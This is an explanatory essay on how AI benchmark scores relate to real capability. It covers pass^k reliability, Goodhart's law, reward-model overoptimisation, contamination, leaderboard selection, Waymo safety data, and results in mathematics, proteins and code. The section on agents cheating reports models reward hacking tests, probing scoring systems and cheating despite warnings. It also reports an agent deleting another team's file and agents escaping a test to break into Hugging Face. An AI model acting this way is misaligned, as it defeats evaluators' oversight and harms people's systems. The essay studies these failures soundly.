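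Researchers average *p*ᵏ across a benchmark's tasks, which can separate systems with the same ordinary score. Suppose one system has a 90% chance of success on every task, while another always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and always fails on the rest. Both score 90% on single tries. When all eight of eight tries must succeed, the first scores 43% and the second still scores 90%. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts a customer-service test to Southeast Asian languages, divides the repeated-try score by the single-try score to measure how consistently a system repeats its successes. The result is 0.48 for the first system and 1 for the second. The second is easier to work with because its owner can learn which tasks not to give it.

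Nobody knows the true *p* for a task, so evaluators estimate pass^*k* from a limited number of tries. If a model succeeds on 8 of 10 tries, 70 of the 210 possible sets of four tries contain only successes, so the estimate for *k* = 4 is about 33%. Raising the observed 80% to the fourth power would give 41%, but this method overestimates on average because chance variation in the observed rate raises the average of its fourth power.

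*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^*k* for systems that deal with customers. A language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline, with a name, a history and a request. The system being tested talks to this customer, follows a written policy, and uses software tools to look up and change records. At the end, a program checks whether the database is in the state it should be in. GPT-4o, one of the best models of the day, completed fewer than half of the tasks. Its pass^8 on the shop tasks, the chance of succeeding on all eight tries at a task, was below 25%. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends the test for studying reliability, partly because errors can accumulate over its long conversations.

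Those results are old. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 completed 98.7% of the telephone-company tasks in the test's successor. Even a score this high could reflect different levels of reliability. If the failures were spread evenly over the tasks, the model would succeed at a task eight times in a row only 90% of the time. If they all came from one or two broken tasks, it would be almost perfectly reliable on the rest.

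### Humanity's First Exam

The leading models of late 2026 can prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but they still sometimes miscount the coffee mugs in a photograph. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from such mistakes. They began with social-media posts that mocked new models for failing at simple tasks, and expanded these into a trial set of 500 questions. From that set they identified 23 separate abilities, such as counting objects, naming colours and following an instruction not to do something.

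They then wrote new questions and kept only those that tested a single ability and that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to agree that each question was easy to explain, that people could answer it without expert knowledge, and that a failure by a leading model would look absurd. One question that was kept shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The finished exam has 544 questions in 20 categories, arranged in families of four, each with an original question and three close variants.

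Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. On single tries, the top five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. Given several tries, they solved every question. But when a model got credit for a family of questions only if it answered all the variants correctly on repeated tries, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identifies the model that scored 92.4% as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Smaller, faster models did much worse. One scored only 18.6% on the strict measure, although it solved nearly every question at least once in four tries.

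A drop from about 97% to 86% is smaller than independent errors would produce. A model that got each answer right 97% of the time, independently, would get all 16 answers (four tries at each of four questions) right only 61% of the time. The leading models' mistakes therefore cluster in certain families of questions. This is fairly good news for people who use the models, since they can learn to avoid a predictable weakness.

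The exam doesn't measure how often models fail at simple tasks in general. The builders kept only questions that at least one model had already failed, so the exam has a much larger share of questions that models get wrong than ordinary use does. If questions like these made up 1% of what people ask, a failure rate of 14% on them would add only 0.14 percentage points to the overall failure rate. People would not score 100% on the strict measure either. The builders aimed for tasks that a majority of people can do, and someone counting mugs in sixteen pictures will eventually make a mistake.

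Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols. This is consistent with models misreading the picture at the start and then reasoning from a wrong fact. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) supports this explanation with different tasks, such as judging whether an object would fit through a gap. It sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models according to their cause. Misjudging something visible in the picture caused 53% of the failures, failing to infer something the picture only implied caused 41%, and errors in abstract reasoning caused just 5%.

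Different models also tended to fail for the same reason. On a task that at least five models got wrong, typically 80% of the failures had the same cause. The models did not necessarily give the same wrong answer, but a company that uses one model to check another will probably catch fewer of these errors than if the models failed independently.

*HumanSightBench* (2026) avoids the main weakness of Humanity's First Exam as evidence about vision. It selected 2,876 questions because ordinary people could answer them reliably from the picture alone, not because models failed them. The questions cover seven kinds of task, from reading text to following a line or an object. Models still showed consistent weaknesses, so their trouble with pictures is not just a result of selecting questions they get wrong.

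### Driverless cars and rare failures

A percentage score is almost useless for judging a driverless car's safety. In the American cities where Waymo runs robotaxis, human drivers have about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so they complete 99.9996% of their miles without one. Waymo's cars have 0.67 per million, or 99.9999% of miles without one. Both scores round to 100% at two decimal places, although the human crash rate is more than five times as high.

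Failures this rare take an enormous amount of driving to measure. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, worked out how far a fleet would have to travel to demonstrate its safety. If a fleet causes deaths at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *m* miles is *e*^(−*rm*). *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives the human rate they used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To be 95% confident that a fleet is at least that good, *e*^(−*rm*) has to fall to 5%, so

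*m* = ln(20) / *r* ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than twelve years. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish that the cars were safe before companies put them on sale.

Ten years later, Waymo has driven about that far by carrying paying passengers. Its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers on the same kinds of road, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

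| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

The last row represents about 3 crashes, where average human drivers would have had about 58. The numbers are small, but a difference that large is very unlikely to be luck. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a journal article by Waymo's researchers, reported similar results for the first 56.7 million miles. It looked at 11 types of crash and found none in which the cars did significantly worse than people.

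Waymo is judging its own product, so an outside check matters. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) did one in *Rise of the machines* for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Their main difficulty was deciding what counts as a crash. Companies had to report even a car scraping its underside while entering a car park, but people report only about half of their crashes to the police. They read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them.

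By that standard, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than people between 2021 and 2024. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), crash rates varied by city, from 76% lower in Phoenix to 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower overall, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. The calculation relies on 64 crashes and on the researchers' judgement about what people would report. But companies still report more of their crashes than people do, which would tend to make Waymo look worse, so the study is good evidence that the advantage is real.

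This evidence covers only Waymo. Other companies don't publish how many driverless miles they travel, so nobody outside them can calculate their crash rates. Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out motorways, where its cars have driven too little for a useful figure, and none of the cities it includes gets much snow. The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a car that beats it would reduce the number of injuries on the road but is not necessarily safer than a sober, attentive person.

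Deaths remain the hardest outcome to judge. At the rate RAND used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record of no deaths would barely be enough to show an improvement. Waymo acknowledges that it has not yet driven far enough to compare deaths separately, and counts them together with serious injuries. The combined figure is encouraging because crashes that seriously injure people are also the ones most likely to kill them. It would be misleading if the cars avoided most serious crashes but an unusually high share of the rest were fatal.

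Crash rates also miss dangerous driving that happens to hurt nobody. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its lights flashing. Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that, according to Texas officials, Waymo's cars had illegally passed such buses at least 19 times since the start of the school year. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. On 12 January 2026 one of its cars passed another stopped bus in Austin while children were getting on. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, opened an inquiry into this incident and a second one on 14 January.

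Human drivers pass stopped school buses too, so the count doesn't prove that Waymo's cars do it more often. But unlike one person's mistake, a fault in Waymo's software can affect every car that runs it. By June 2026, Waymo's figures for Austin showed 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and no serious injuries in 21 million miles. Passing a stopped bus doesn't change either figure unless the car hits someone.

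## What happens to a score once people and models aim at it?

A score can become a worse guide to the real goal because people try to raise it. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 article on monetary policy that any statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known later wording of Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is too strong. Programmers tried for decades to raise their programs' chess ratings, and the ratings still tracked progress towards beating the world champion.

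### Four ways to lose the goal

How much a metric degrades depends on what goes wrong. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways a metric can fail, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart happens whenever the metric measures the goal imperfectly. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest applicants are unlikely to be the best players.

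Extremal Goodhart occurs when someone pushes a metric beyond the range in which it was a good guide to the goal. For example, wind speed changes with height differently near the ground than it does higher up, so a rule learned near the ground will eventually fail as someone climbs higher to find more wind.

Causal Goodhart occurs when an action changes the metric without changing the goal. For example, a teacher can raise pupils' marks by falsifying them, without teaching the pupils anything more.

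Adversarial Goodhart involves someone whose aims differ from those of whoever set the metric. In a possibly untrue story about colonial India, the authorities paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill for the reward.

### Why the winner usually disappoints

The regressional variant is simple enough to calculate. Suppose a system's score is its true ability plus an error, and both are normally distributed and independent of each other. The expected ability of a system with a given score is

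average ability + (score − average score) · *V*₁ / (*V*₁ + *V*₂),

where *V*₁ is the variance of ability and *V*₂ is the variance of the error. If the variances are equal, the fraction is one half. A system that scores 20 points above average should therefore be only about 10 points above average in ability.

Suppose ability and score both average 50, and ability and error each have a standard deviation of 10. The best-scoring of 100 systems will typically score about 85 and have an ability of about 68. The best-scoring of 1,000 will score about 96 and have an ability of about 73. The gap between score and ability grows, but so does the winner's ability. In this model, choosing by score is inefficient but never harmful, and anyone who knows the size of the error can correct for it.

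Rare but very large errors are more dangerous. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that the outcome of pushing a metric further depends on how often such errors occur. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing further is useless, from a strong form, in which it damages the goal.

Suppose a program writes many answers to a question and sends the one that an automatic grader scores highest. The answers' quality averages 50, with a standard deviation of 10. The grader's score matches an answer's quality exactly, except that one answer in a thousand contains a quirk that gets it full marks regardless of its quality.

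| Answers to choose from | Chance that at least one has the quirk | Average quality of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 65 |
| 100 | 10% | 73 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 62 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 50 |

The chosen answer's grade rises with each row, but with 10,000 answers to choose from, the program's choice is no better than a random one. If the quirk also makes answers worse, a random choice would be better.

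### Over-optimising a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in language models. Developers often train a chatbot to score highly with a reward model, which has learned to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. This score is a proxy for people's preferences, and the researchers wanted to know how far they could raise it before the answers got worse.

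Collecting enough human opinions would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score as the true one. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on most of those labels. They raised the proxy score in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, a language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the language model so that it gives high-scoring answers more often.

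They expressed the amount of optimisation as a distance *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of different answers have moved from those of the original model. If the original model's true score is 0, the true score *R* after optimisation closely followed

*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*) for best-of-*n* sampling, and

*R* = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*) for reinforcement learning.

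In both formulas, *α* describes the early gains and *β* describes how quickly they turn into losses, but the values of these constants differ between the two methods. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at *d* = *e*^(*α*/*β* − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times its peak distance.

For best-of-*n* sampling, *d*² is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With invented constants of *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25, choosing from 10 answers gives a true score of 0.83. The score peaks at 1.00 with about 150 answers, then falls to 0.95 with 1,000 and 0.66 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using results for up to 1,000 answers and then tested it on up to 60,000, which makes its good fit much more convincing.

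True scores rose higher when the proxy was larger or trained on more comparisons. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance from the original model. The common safeguard of penalising that distance helped no more than stopping training early, though the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

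Regressional Goodhart can't explain the fall in the true score, because in the simple model ability always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are usually better in a reward model's training data, the model may learn that longer is always better, and optimisation will then produce answers far longer than anyone wants.

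The experiment's "true" score came from another model. People sometimes prefer an answer that only looks right, and the experiment doesn't measure this difference between what people choose and what they want. The language models were also too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, so the curves may not hold for stronger models.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements as the true measure, and the reinforcement-learning formula fitted well. A different formula fitted about as well, so the results are better evidence for the rise and fall than for the exact curve. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

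Developers would also like to know how much extra human data would delay the peak. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data but did not find an explicit law for its effect. In an ordinary project, developers can't see the peak. They use a proxy because the true score is expensive to measure, and the proxy's score usually keeps rising after the true score has started to fall.

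### Questions that models have already seen

A benchmark can leak into a model's training without anyone cheating, because developers train on huge amounts of web text, which includes published tests and discussions of their answers. Suppose a model could solve 60% of a test unaided but has memorised the answers to a random 30% of the questions. It will score 72%, ahead of a better model that solves 70% and has memorised nothing.

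Researchers can look for contamination by writing new questions that closely resemble the old ones. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) describes a new test modelled on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Some families of models did worse on the new problems, which suggests they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models did about equally well on both, so their high scores were mostly genuine.

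Contamination did more damage to SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024. It contains 500 problems from open-source software projects. A model has to change the code to fix each problem, and automated tests then check the result. Three engineers had reviewed each problem, and the benchmark became a standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it.

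OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, the first of which is faulty marking. Engineers re-examined 138 problems that one of the company's models often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. One test requires a specific function name that the problem's description never mentions. The faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that failed all of them could score at most about 84%. The best published score was 80.9%.

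The other reason is contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning included a detail from the software's later release notes that the tests required but the description did not. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three could reproduce details of some of the original problems or fixes, and Gemini 3 Flash needed only a problem's identification number.

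OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark in training. Its evidence shows that the models had seen some of the problems, but not how many points this added. The 31 near-impossible problems are worth about 6 percentage points, which gives a rough idea of how much exposure added to GPT-5.2's score.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. It withdrew that advice in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives the example of a task whose description specifies one space where the hidden test requires two.

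The best model's score of 80.3% means it passed about 587 tasks. OpenAI's automated review, which a researcher checked, counted 200 broken tasks, and its engineers counted 249. Even if the model passed every sound task, it must also have passed at least 56 broken ones by the lower count, or 105 by the higher. Some of those passes may have come from memory or lucky guesses. Others probably came from lenient tests, since the engineers judged that an incomplete fix could pass in 9.4% of all tasks.

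### Submitting only the best version

A company can also raise its published score by testing many versions of a model and reporting only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most from private testing on Chatbot Arena, where visitors' votes determine the ratings. In the paper's simulation, testing ten versions raised the best rating by about 100 points. The researchers also submitted several private versions to the real site and found that this could raise the best rating even when the versions were identical or nearly identical.

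The best of ten normally distributed ratings is, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. A 100-point gain therefore implies a standard deviation of about 65 points, which could reflect luck, real differences between versions, or both. Collecting new votes on the chosen version would remove the luck but not a real advantage in winning votes, which might come from style.

The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis and replied that any company could submit more models, so those that submitted fewer were not treated unfairly. Choosing the best version before release is also a normal part of development. But equal access doesn't help readers who see only the chosen version's rating and don't know how many others were tested.

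### How often do agents cheat?

Until recently, most of those gaming AI tests were developers, but now models do it too. Developers use reinforcement learning to reward models for completing tasks, and a model may learn to earn the reward in an unintended way, which NIST and others call reward hacking. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes models that searched online for existing solutions or tried to hack into a test's systems to find the code that scored them. It calls this cheating, but doesn't imply that the models intended to deceive anyone.

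The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks. GPT-5.4 did so 14.1% of the time.

Cheating can raise scores substantially. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports a study by the security company Dreadnode in which 22 models attempted 23 cybersecurity tasks. On average, they passed 41.5% of the time, but passed without cheating only 26.1% of the time. The lower figure may understate their ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have solved the task honestly without it.

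Those runs included no instruction against cheating. When the researchers listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Some of the original cheating may have come from unclear rules. But eight models still passed tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and four cheated more often after a warning than before.

The most recent comparison, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, covers a wider range of work. The security company launched it in December 2026 to�report how often 20 models cheated in 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to free disk space and deleted a large file another team was still using. The table gives some of the rates, including four from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI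 займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

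With only 25 scenarios, the difference between 0.8% and 1.1% means little, but the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be explained by Gray Swan's choice of scenarios. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so the way a company builds its models doesn't make frequent cheating inevitable.

Differences this large could easily distort a ranking. Suppose two agents can each solve 40% of a benchmark's tasks honestly. If one passes 1% of the remaining tasks by cheating and the other passes half of them that way, they will score 40.6% and 70%.

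Serious incidents can happen even when rates are low. InternetUA also reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a controlled test and broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

### Private tests, fresh questions and several metrics

Keeping a test private makes it much harder to memorise. Gray Swan does this with its scenarios, and OpenAI now favours tests that experts write privately. But outsiders can't check the answers. Researchers found the faults in ImageNet and MMLU because anyone could inspect them, and equally bad marking in a private test might go unnoticed for years.

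Keeping a test private also doesn't prevent selection. Suppose a developer submits ten equally good versions of a model to a private test with 500 questions, and each would get 80% right in the long run. The best of the ten will typically score nearly 83%, even though nobody has seen the questions.

Fresh questions prevent models from relying on memorised answers, but they have to be as hard as the old ones, or a change in the score may reflect the questions more than the models. Replacing ImageNet's photographs showed how difficult it is to match the original difficulty. Developers can also adapt to a type of question without seeing the exact wording. Visitors to Chatbot Arena constantly write new requests, yet *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models may still overfit to the formats and subjects popular there.

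In training, the equivalent of fresh questions is to periodically collect new human opinions and build a new reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing reinforcement learning into *k* such stages would add *βd* ln *k* to the true score. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.5, training against a single reward model would return the true score to 0 at a distance of about 7.4, while two stages, each half that length, would leave it at about 2.6. They had not tested this, and expected the formula to fail if the stages became too short. New reward models would also not remove the regressional part of the problem.

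Using several metrics helps most when their errors differ. In the earlier example with equal variances, a system chosen on one score was expected to keep 50% of its apparent advantage. Averaging four scores with independent errors raises that expected share to 80%. But if half of each metric's error variance is common to all of them, for example because every grader prefers long answers, four metrics raise it only to 62%, and adding more can't raise it above 67%.

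None of these remedies catches an agent that reaches the right result in a forbidden way. AISI reviews runs by hand for every capability evaluation it publishes, so it can check how a model got its answer as well as whether the answer was right. This takes a lot of skilled labour, and the institute warns that more capable models could find unforeseen cheats or try harder to hide them.

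## How have high scores compared with results in real work?

Researchers in several fields have compared AI systems' test scores with their results in real work. In mathematics, the results have gone far beyond what the tests could measure, but in medical advice, models that performed almost perfectly on their own gave no measurable help to the people who used them.

### Mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school students six problems worth seven points each. Contestants must write full proofs, so guessing the final answer earns little. In 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42. Richard Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported that RedNote, a Chinese social media company, scored 42 the following July with the lightest model in a family of three.

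The Olympiad was now saturated. By the autumn, models were working on questions that no competition would set.

Two of those questions concern textbook problems. In 3SUM, a program gets *n* numbers and must decide whether any three add up to zero. In all-pairs shortest paths, it gets a network of *n* points and must find the shortest distance between every pair. Standard methods take about *n*² steps for the first and *n*³ for the second. Decades of work had reduced these running times only slightly, and many computer scientists worked on the assumption that nobody could lower either exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

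Anthropic's model Claude found the algorithm in a session of 16 million output tokens with no human input. An employee had asked an internal version of Claude to check and improve some cryptographic constructions whose security depends on a related problem being hard, but it instead found a faster way to solve the problem.

Earlier researchers had reduced both textbook problems to multiplying two long, thin tables of numbers, where only some entries of the product matter. The obvious options were to compute every entry or to compute the wanted ones one at a time. Claude modified a 1982 multiplication method to skip operations needed only for unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar changes to other methods without success. After Anthropic shared the algorithm with them in September, they simplified and extended it. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for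 3SUM and APSP* (2026) appeared the same month as their paper.

The result fully meets a theoretical goal but has almost no practical benefit. For a million numbers, *n*² is only about 1% larger than *n*^1.9992, and the new method's extra bookkeeping would almost certainly add more steps than that saves. Even without the bookkeeping, the method would halve the number of steps only at about 2¹²⁵⁰ numbers, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

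The same is true of a result on minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The best earlier method that used no randomness took slightly more than linear time, because of an extra factor that stays below 5 for any network a computer could store. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song (2026), removed that factor. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) says this had been a huge open problem for decades, and quotes the three researchers' statement that the main ideas of the algorithm were "entirely generated by AI". The AI was OpenAI's 6.2 Astra, and the researchers checked its argument, then simplified and clarified it.

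### Why a proof is a good test

Benchmark questions have known answers, so a model's answers to them are useful only as evidence of how it would do on other questions. Contamination, easy samples and wrong answer keys can all weaken that evidence. A proof of an open problem is useful in itself, whether or not the problem is typical of others, and the model can't have memorised a published answer because there isn't one.

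Mathematicians can also check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. Lean, a proof assistant, is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so it rejects an argument that is fluent but wrong. Anthropic used a model to write out the main 3SUM and shortest-path results in Lean, together with all the earlier results they rely on. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper, but the statement is usually much shorter than the proof. Anthropic did not formalise the versions for arbitrary real numbers, so readers depend on the written argument for those.

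Mathematicians usually want to understand a theorem as well as know that it is true. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 research results, including a proof of the unique games conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The proof has a Lean certificate, which confirms that it is correct but doesn't measure how readable it is. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the 372 proofs so far. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards proving the conjecture for many years, found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help".

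A list of solved problems also doesn't give a success rate, because it leaves out the attempts that failed.

### Protein structures

Biologists had a good test for predictions of protein shape long before any method did well on it. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape by experiment can take years. Since 1994, the organisers of the CASP competition have given entrants the amino acid sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so entrants are very unlikely to have seen the answers.

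CASP's main score is the global distance test, or GDT. The assessors lay the predicted chain over the measured one as closely as they can and calculate

GDT = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4,

where *P*₁ is the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1 ångström of their measured position, *P*₂ the percentage within 2, and so on. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the width of a carbon atom.

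At CASP14 in 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 overall and 87.0 in the hardest category. Its predecessor had won two years earlier with a median just under 60 in that category. John Moult, one of CASP's founders, said that researchers informally regarded a score of about 90 as competitive with experiment.

The comparison with experiment makes this score more informative than most, because it ties a point on the scale to something outside the competition. But experiments have errors too, and a protein's shape varies slightly from one crystal to another. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (2024), Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues found that two structures of the same protein from different crystals typically differed by about 0.6 ångströms. AlphaFold's predictions came close to that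 repeatability, typically differing from the measured structures by about 1.0 ångströms.

The measured structure can also be wrong. On one CASP14 protein, no entrant scored above about 47. The reference structure came from nuclear magnetic resonance, and researchers who later reanalysed the measurements concluded that AlphaFold's model fitted them better than the reference did.

Two predictions with the same GDT can be useful for different things. Suppose one places 92.5% of the amino acids within 1 ångström of their correct positions and the rest more than 8 ångströms away, while the other places 70% within 1 ångström and all of them within 2. Both score 92.5. The first is excellent unless a drug would bind to the misplaced part, in which case the second is far better.

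AlphaFold's high score carried over to laboratory work. Andrei Lupas, a biologist who helped assess CASP14, had spent about ten years trying to solve one protein's structure from X-ray data. His group solved it in half an hour using AlphaFold's prediction. DeepMind later published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and two of AlphaFold's developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

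Most biologists want a structure for some further purpose, and results in those uses have been mixed. In *Benchmarking AlphaFold-enabled molecular docking predictions for antibiotic discovery*, Felix Wong and colleagues (2022) used software to predict which of 218 antibacterial compounds would bind to which bacterial proteins, based on AlphaFold's structures. They then tested 12 of the proteins in the laboratory. On a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1, the predictions scored 0.48. Predictions based on structures from experiments scored about the same, so the problem was the binding software, and AlphaFold structures with a GDT of 100 would not have helped.

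AlphaFold 2 usually gives one shape for a protein that may switch between several, and its developers did not design it to predict the effect of a single mutation. CASP14 was a fair test of finding a protein's shape from its sequence, but designing a drug involves many other problems.

### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark that OpenAI abandoned in early 2026, grades a model's code with two sets of tests, as Epoch AI explains. The first set fails on the original program and should pass once the model has fixed the problem. The second set already passes and should still pass afterwards, so a model can't get credit for a fix that breaks something those tests cover. Neither set checks whether the code is readable or follows the project's conventions. Both matter a great deal to the project's maintainers, who decide what code to merge and then have to look after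 it.

In 2025 METR compared automated tests with its staff's judgement on 18 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests about 38% of the time, but the staff found none of its solutions ready to merge. The tasks were large, with human solutions changing more than 500 lines on average.

For a bigger follow-up, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches, or proposed changes, by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, along with 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before. They did not know who or what had written each patch.

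On average, the models' code passed the tests on about 56% of the problems, and the maintainers would have merged it on about 21%. But the maintainers also accepted only 68% of the human patches, all of which had originally been accepted. Dividing the models' 21% by 68% to adjust for this gives a little over 30%, and METR puts the remaining gap between the pass rate and the merge rate at 24 percentage points.

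The sample included only 47 human patches, so the true acceptance rate for human code could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. METR's margin of error leaves out this uncertainty. Over that range, the gap would be about 18 to 30 points, so strict reviewing alone is very unlikely to explain it.

Maintainers rejected different models' code for different reasons. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 problems and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse. Maintainers would merge about the same share of code from Claude Opus 4 as from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But many of Opus 4's solutions that would previously have failed the tests had no problem worse than poor style, an improvement that the merge rate doesn't measure.

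METR also estimated that the merge rate was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score. This is much weaker evidence. When METR kept only the models that were the best when they were released, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

These figures don't measure the most the models could do. A human programmer would normally get comments from the maintainer and try again, while each model got one attempt. METR thinks better instructions would probably fix many of the style problems. On the other hand, METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which they would normally expect a contributor to supply.

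OpenAI explains that the over-strict tests it found often exist because programmers wrote them to check one specific change. OpenAI examined problems that a model often failed, while METR looked mostly at solutions that had passed. In a small check of solutions that had failed, METR found a wrongly rejected one on only one problem out of 27. The two findings are compatible, since strict tests show up among failures and lenient ones among passes.

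In another METR experiment, in early 2025, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer to finish tasks on their own projects when they were allowed to use AI. By then, leading models could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own. Code that passes its tests but needs rewriting may partly explain this contrast, although developers working with an AI tool are doing something quite different from a model working alone.

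### Chatbots as medical advisers

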